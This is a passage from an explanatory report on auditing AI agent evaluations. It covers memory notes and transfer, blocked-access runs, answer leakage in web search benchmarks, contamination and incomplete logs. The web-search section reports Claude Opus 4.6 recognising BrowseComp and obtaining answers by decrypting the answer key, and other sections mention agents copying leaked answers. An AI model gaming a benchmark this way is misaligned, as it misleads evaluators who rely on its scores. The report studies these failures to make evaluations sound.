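ReasoningBank, an established method that saves lessons from both successes and failures, did worse than using no memory on both benchmarks. The 2.5-point drop on ALFWorld could easily be chance. The 6.2-point drop on WebShop is about two and a half standard errors, which suggests a real effect but is not conclusive with only three runs. MIRIX-2.0's lead on ALFWorld is also uncertain because its runs varied so much.

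The two older methods ranked in the opposite order in the games of Li and colleagues, where ReasoningBank helped and Agent Workflow Memory had almost no effect. One likely reason is that an agent in an unfamiliar game has few early successes, so a method that saves only successful workflows has little to save. The agent also has no other way to learn the invented rules, so even rough lessons are valuable. In ALFWorld, the agent already passes most tasks without notes, and a lesson can distract it from what it would have done correctly. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the reversal.

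The results by task type fit this account. With MIRIX-2.0, the pass rate rose from 47.8% to 73.9% on tasks that involve heating an object and from 60.2% to 74.2% on cleaning tasks. It fell on three other types, including simply finding an object and putting it somewhere. Huang and colleagues suggest that notes help most when the agent is missing a step, and can get in the way when it already knows what to do. Reporting only the average would hide both the large gains and the losses.

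### What separates near from far transfer

The table arranges the main comparisons roughly by how much the new tasks shared with the old ones.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Did the notes help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Task types, tools and often the object | The particular chore | Yes, but with no placebo or control |
| Li and colleagues | The hidden rules of the game | Menus, characters or layouts | Yes, with most kinds of notes |
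| Yu and colleagues, retail | Tools, policies and common failures | Customers and orders | Yes, mainly through the goal tracker |
| Lin and colleagues, other businesses | The general job of serving customers | Policies, tools and procedures | Slightly less than in the original business, on average |
| Ji and colleagues | One mechanism | The variables and the other equations | Unclear for the agents' own programs; yes for correct ones |

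In the near cases, the agent can use a note almost as written. A record of heating an egg in one kitchen lists actions that also work in the next, and a rule about the king's tastes applies directly to a new menu. In the far cases, the agent first has to decide which part of the note still applies. It failed to do this when using the telecom playbook on the airline task, where it recognised a complaint and followed the telecom procedure. In the simulated worlds, the agent had to find the shared mechanism inside a program and apply it to different variables.

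Errors in the notes probably also matter more when the new task differs from the original. An agent can succeed when it repeats a task using a note that is right only by coincidence, such as "always choose the first dish", but the note fails once the coincidence no longer holds. On the related worlds, agents with a wrong program did no better than agents with none.

These studies don't show how quickly the benefit falls as tasks become less similar, because they used different models, kinds of notes and measures. To find out, an operator would have to test one frozen set of notes on tasks that are less and less like the original ones. Yu and colleagues found a possible limit on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have little in common. In thirteen attempts to build a memory that would carry over between tasks, none of the proposed repairs passed their check.

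Before running anything, the auditor can write down how each line of the billing agent's summary from last week should affect its performance. The advice to reproduce the bug first should help equally on the related payroll task and on the control. The advice to check the order of operations should help mainly on the related task. The line that names `invoice.py` should help on neither, and may mislead the agent in the reshuffled version, where that file has a new name. If the agent improves on the reshuffled version but not on the payroll program, the operator can say that the notes help with this bug in other billing code, but not that the agent has learned to find this kind of mistake in general.

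## When a blocked run gives the wrong verdict

Even a careful audit can underrate or overrate an agent. If the block removes more than the answer, a capable agent may fail and seem able only to copy or remember. If part of the answer gets through, or the new tasks are too similar to the old ones, an agent may seem to have learned a method when it hasn't.

### Blocks that remove more than the answer

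If the billing agent passes the open run but fails the blocked one, the auditor might wrongly report that the agent passed only by reading the fix. The whitelist may also have removed documentation or another tool that the agent needed.

We can estimate how large this error can be from Wang and colleagues' study of medical questions. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent that searches the web, on MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 questions from medical licensing and specialty exams. The agent scored 40.61% with web search and 28.45% without. An auditor who treated the run without search as the blocked run would report an access gap of about 12 points.

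However, the agent retrieved a leaked answer for only 23 of the questions, and it answered 17 of those correctly. Even if it would have failed all 17 without the leaks, they would account for only 0.7 points of the drop. The detector misses some leaks (on a smaller benchmark, it found 83.3% of those that people had identified), but probably not nearly enough to explain the rest. The agent scored lower mainly because it lost access to legitimate evidence.

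The same comparison is harder to interpret on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Without search, the score fell from 87.34% to 72.47%. With search, the agent had retrieved leaked answers on 507 of the 2,089 questions and answered 481 of those correctly (23% of the benchmark). The leaks could explain the whole drop of about 15 points or only a small part of it, depending on how many of the 481 questions the agent could have answered without them.

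An agent may also copy an answer that it could have worked out, as the rise in clean solves under anti-cheating prompts suggests.

### Separating the answer from the tools

Before attributing a failure to the missing answer, the auditor should check that the task is still possible under the block. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, identifies exactly one task that its network limits alone make impossible. For every other dependency outside the approved list, the agent can get an equivalent from an approved site. For example, if the usual archive of R packages is blocked, the agent can install the same packages from another channel. But it has to think of the substitute and spend steps on it, so the block can make a task harder even when the task is still solvable.

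*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check for tasks in which information changes while the agent works. A script has to complete every generated task before any agent runs. An auditor could write such a script for the billing task. If it only typed in the maintainers' fix, however, it would show that the agent can edit the program and submit a solution, but not that it can find the bug with the remaining tools. A better test would be to have a programmer who has never seen the fix try the task in the sandbox with the agent's tools.

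The auditor can also add a run that hides only the answer. The auditor removes the solution files and blocks the pages that contain the fix, but the agent keeps its search tool, the documentation and everything else from the open run. Suppose the agent passes 30 of 40 tasks in the open runs, 27 with only the answer hidden, and 18 under the full whitelist. The agent passes 12 fewer tasks under the whitelist than in the open runs, but hiding the answer alone accounts for only three of those, so the lost tools may explain the other nine. But the narrower block leaves more routes to the answer open, so the auditor has to check the transcripts of the 27 passes for other copies of the fix before attributing all nine to the lost tools.

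Another control is to keep the whitelist but put the maintainers' fix back in the prompt. If the agent still fails, the whitelist is probably preventing it from applying the fix or running the tests. If it passes, the allowed tools are sufficient for using a fix it has been given, but may not be sufficient for finding one.

Kadu and colleagues ran an experiment of this type, keeping the tools the same and varying only the displayed information. The agent had to book a clinic appointment. After the agent had seen a session's location, the booking system changed it without notice. The agent could reopen the original record in every condition.

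| What Claude Opus 5 saw before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the record | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

Thirteen tasks succeeded with the location shown but failed with the reminder alone, and none did the reverse (p = 0.0002). The agent could evidently complete the booking with its tools, so broken tools don't explain the earlier failures. The missing information doesn't fully explain them either, because the agent could have looked it up, though it followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder. Showing the location also saved steps, which may have helped because the agent was limited to 48 actions. The location was a single fact, not a worked solution, but an auditor can use the same design with a reference answer.

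The type of failure matters too. In a second task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim after the policy's limit had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly approved none of ten claims without extra information, and five when it was shown the current policy again. In the other five cases, it used all 40 of its actions without approving anything. An auditor who looked only at the score might have concluded that the information didn't help in those five cases, but the agent may have just needed more actions.

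### A test of web search

An auditor can't switch off web search when search is the skill under test, as it is in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require an agent to find information on the web. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model recognised the test and obtained the answers.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores after a better detector flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the counts for the model working alone and for a setup in which a coordinating agent divided each question among several other agents.

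| Configuration | Newly flagged answers | How Anthropic treated them | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran the questions; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Single agent | 3 | Marked them as wrong without a rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% |

The two corrections each removed three passes but support different conclusions. With several agents, the model could answer eight of the 11 questions without the leaks that Anthropic had found. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9% and treated those eight as questions the model couldn't answer. The single agent might also have answered some of its three questions correctly on a rerun.

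For a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that five of 11 flagged answers were still correct when rerun with the updated blocklist. Across the two models, 13 of the 22 questions were answered correctly again. Some of the nine failures may be due to chance, because Anthropic reran only questions that the models had passed. Some of the 13 correct answers could have come from copies that the blocklist missed.

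Anthropic also ran Humanity's Last Exam with web access, applying a blocklist to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed every transcript, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked answers wrong where a leak was confirmed. Rerunning the flagged questions with the leaks blocked, as on BrowseComp, would have shown how many the model could answer without them.

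Wang and colleagues suggest giving all agents the same closed collection of documents to search. The agents still have to search, and the auditor can inspect everything they could find, although finding a page in a fixed collection is probably easier than finding it on the open web. The collection can also contain the answers. Valyu's research agent, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on 100 questions from a medical exam, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles.

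### Passes that look like transfer

A leak can also distort the tests on new tasks. If the fix for the payroll program is still in a package cache, the agent may find it with or without its notes. The leak then raises both scores and may not affect the difference between them. But if its notes include the tip that package caches often contain a newer version of the program, the agent will score higher with the notes than without them on every new task that has this leak. The auditor will then measure real transfer of a method for finding answers. To distinguish this from a method for fixing bugs, the auditor has to search the new transcripts for copying, as in the original audit.

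What the model remembers from training should likewise help it both with and without the notes, but a note can remind it of something, for example by naming the project a task came from. The original audit's recall tests are therefore worth repeating on the new tasks.

New tasks can also be less new than they look. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. A near-duplicate contains the same underlying problem as a test item in different words. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, for which the training included no duplicates. Accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark.

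An evaluator who tested only the unseen half would have concluded that the model had become better at reasoning in general. A weakness of the comparison is that TrueDetective may have been too hard to show an improvement, since Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing gives about 24%. But the researchers found the same general pattern with other benchmarks, and training on items that resembled the test without duplicating it produced no such gain.

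Their experiments used training, not notes, but notes could have the same effect if they recorded patterns specific to one benchmark, such as where its bugs usually are. The auditor should therefore take some of the related tasks from a different source. Comparing the text of old and new tasks isn't enough. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published methods for removing test items from training data, no single method caught more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates they had found.

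### Logs with missing results

An auditor may report that an agent never broke the rules even though the logs cover only some of its actions. In the insurance experiments, Kadu and colleagues ran the models under a separate user account. The settings let the models read files but denied them a list of other tools. A later check of the logs found no reads of files other than the permitted screenshots.

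| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 24 | 24 |
| Requests to read a file | 385 | 543 |
| Reads outside the permitted files | 0 | 0 |
| Requests for other tools | 21 | 338 |
| Recorded results of those other requests | None | None |

The logs don't show whether the harness carried out the 359 other requests or what the models received. Kadu and colleagues therefore limit their claim of zero violations to file reads. Most of the other requests look harmless. More than half of Sonnet 5's were for a list of other agents, and many of the rest concerned scheduling or reports. The separate account also restricted which files the models could reach, so a leak seems unlikely. But the missing results can't be recovered, so nobody can rule one out.

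The auditor can avoid this by checking in a trial run that the log contains the result of every type of tool call, including refused ones. *EnvOS* doesn't count a pre-run check as passed if it couldn't be carried out. An auditor can likewise report the result of a call as unknown if the log doesn't record it. The auditor may have to do this with commercial research agents. For such agents, Wang and colleagues could see only the final answers, summaries and visited addresses, not the full sequence of searches.

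A checking program can give the wrong verdict even when the logs are complete. Kadu and colleagues had an AI agent from another company, which had no access to their code, create 39 corrupted records of runs. Their checks caught 25 of these, accepted 12 as clean, and rejected three of 16 valid records. A simple log check caught only four of the corrupted records. The researchers dispute 19 of the verdicts the agent had specified, so the true error rates are uncertain. An auditor can run a similar test by inserting known leaks into copies of clean transcripts and counting how many the detector finds.

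### When the agent had its notes

Comparing runs with and without notes can also mislead if the auditor considers only whether the agent has the notes during the final test. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) studied a system with three agents. A working agent attempts training tasks, a second agent collects lessons from those attempts in a shared wiki, and a third uses the wiki to write skills. The working agent then attempts new tasks with those skills.

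The working agent normally can't read the wiki while it is learning. In this setup, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 63.7% on new tasks from four benchmarks. The average fell to 60.9% when the agent could read the wiki during learning. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agent then took some of its knowledge directly from the wiki, so its attempts revealed less about what the skills still lacked.

The evidence for this effect is weak. Scores fell on three benchmarks, most sharply in mathematics (from 72.6% to 64.8%), but rose on spreadsheet tasks (from 76.6% to 80.2%). The researchers also compared the two arrangements after removing the agent that maintains the wiki, which should have left little in it to read. The averages still differed by 3.4 points, more than the 2.8-point fall in the main comparison. Both differences could be noise, even though each score is an average over three runs.

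Suppose a billing agent could read older notes while it worked last week, and left out of its new summary whatever those notes already covered. An auditor who removed the older notes and tested only the summary would underestimate what the agent had recorded. The auditor should therefore log which notes the agent could read during the original task, while writing the summary, and during the test.

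Notes that don't help the model that wrote them may still contain a useful method. On questions about long documents, a small Qwen model scored 30.2% without notes and 28.5% with notes, called skills, developed from its own attempts. The same notes raised a larger Qwen model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues explain that the small model often failed to follow the detailed search instructions. But on spreadsheet tasks, the small model's notes lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%, partly because they contained workarounds that the stronger model didn't need. If notes produce no gain, the auditor can try them with another model before concluding that they contain no useful method.

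### Notes as part of the product

An operator may object that a score without the notes doesn't describe the product customers will use, because the billing agent will always run with its memory switched on. This is a reasonable objection to publishing only the score without notes. If the notes contain general methods, removing them makes the agent look worse than it will be in use.

The score without notes is still worth publishing alongside the score with notes, which may depend on stored answers. The score without notes also indicates how the agent might perform when a new customer starts with an empty memory or an operator deletes outdated notes.

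The operator can publish both scores, as Tang and colleagues do. Across five benchmarks, their results for two Qwen models were as follows:

| Model | Without skills | With skills from its own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 29.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 39.4% | 63.3% |

The larger model scores higher in both columns. But someone who saw only the smaller model's score with skills and the larger model's score without them would wrongly rank the smaller model higher. The skills were developed on tasks separate from the test tasks, so the scores with skills are reasonable estimates for new tasks from the same benchmarks. The operator should state whether its own notes were also developed on tasks separate from the test tasks.

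### From results to verdicts

The table lists the verdict each pattern of results supports. "Pass" and "fail" mean the usual result over repeated runs. The new-task column compares the agent's own notes with placebo notes. A dash means the verdict doesn't depend on that test.

| Open run | Blocked run | Closed-book run | New tasks with notes | Verdict supported | Check still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
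| Pass | Fail | Fail | – | The agent needed something that the block removed | Hide only the answer; then restore the answer and keep the tools restricted |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | – | The agent didn't need the reference answer on these tasks | Look for missed leaks and partial recall |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | – | The model may have recalled the answer, or the task may be easy to guess | Use altered or newer tasks |
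| Pass | Fail | Pass | – | The block probably interfered with the work, since the model can answer without tools | Inspect the tool errors and step limits |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | – | The agent can solve the task, and the open material may have misled it | Repeat both runs; read the open transcripts |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | – | The results say nothing about whether access mattered | Confirm that the task is solvable and the grader works |
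| Pass | Pass | Fail | Gain on related tasks only | The notes probably contain a method for this kind of task | Use related tasks from another source; check for copying |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Similar gain on related and unrelated tasks | The notes contain general advice that helps | Try more distant tasks |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | No gain | The agent can solve the original tasks, but there is no evidence that its notes transfer | Confirm that the notes reached the agent; add tasks; try another model |
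| Pass | Fail | Fail | Gain on related tasks only | The agent needed help on the original tasks, but its notes may still contain a method | Check the notes and the new tasks for shared answers |
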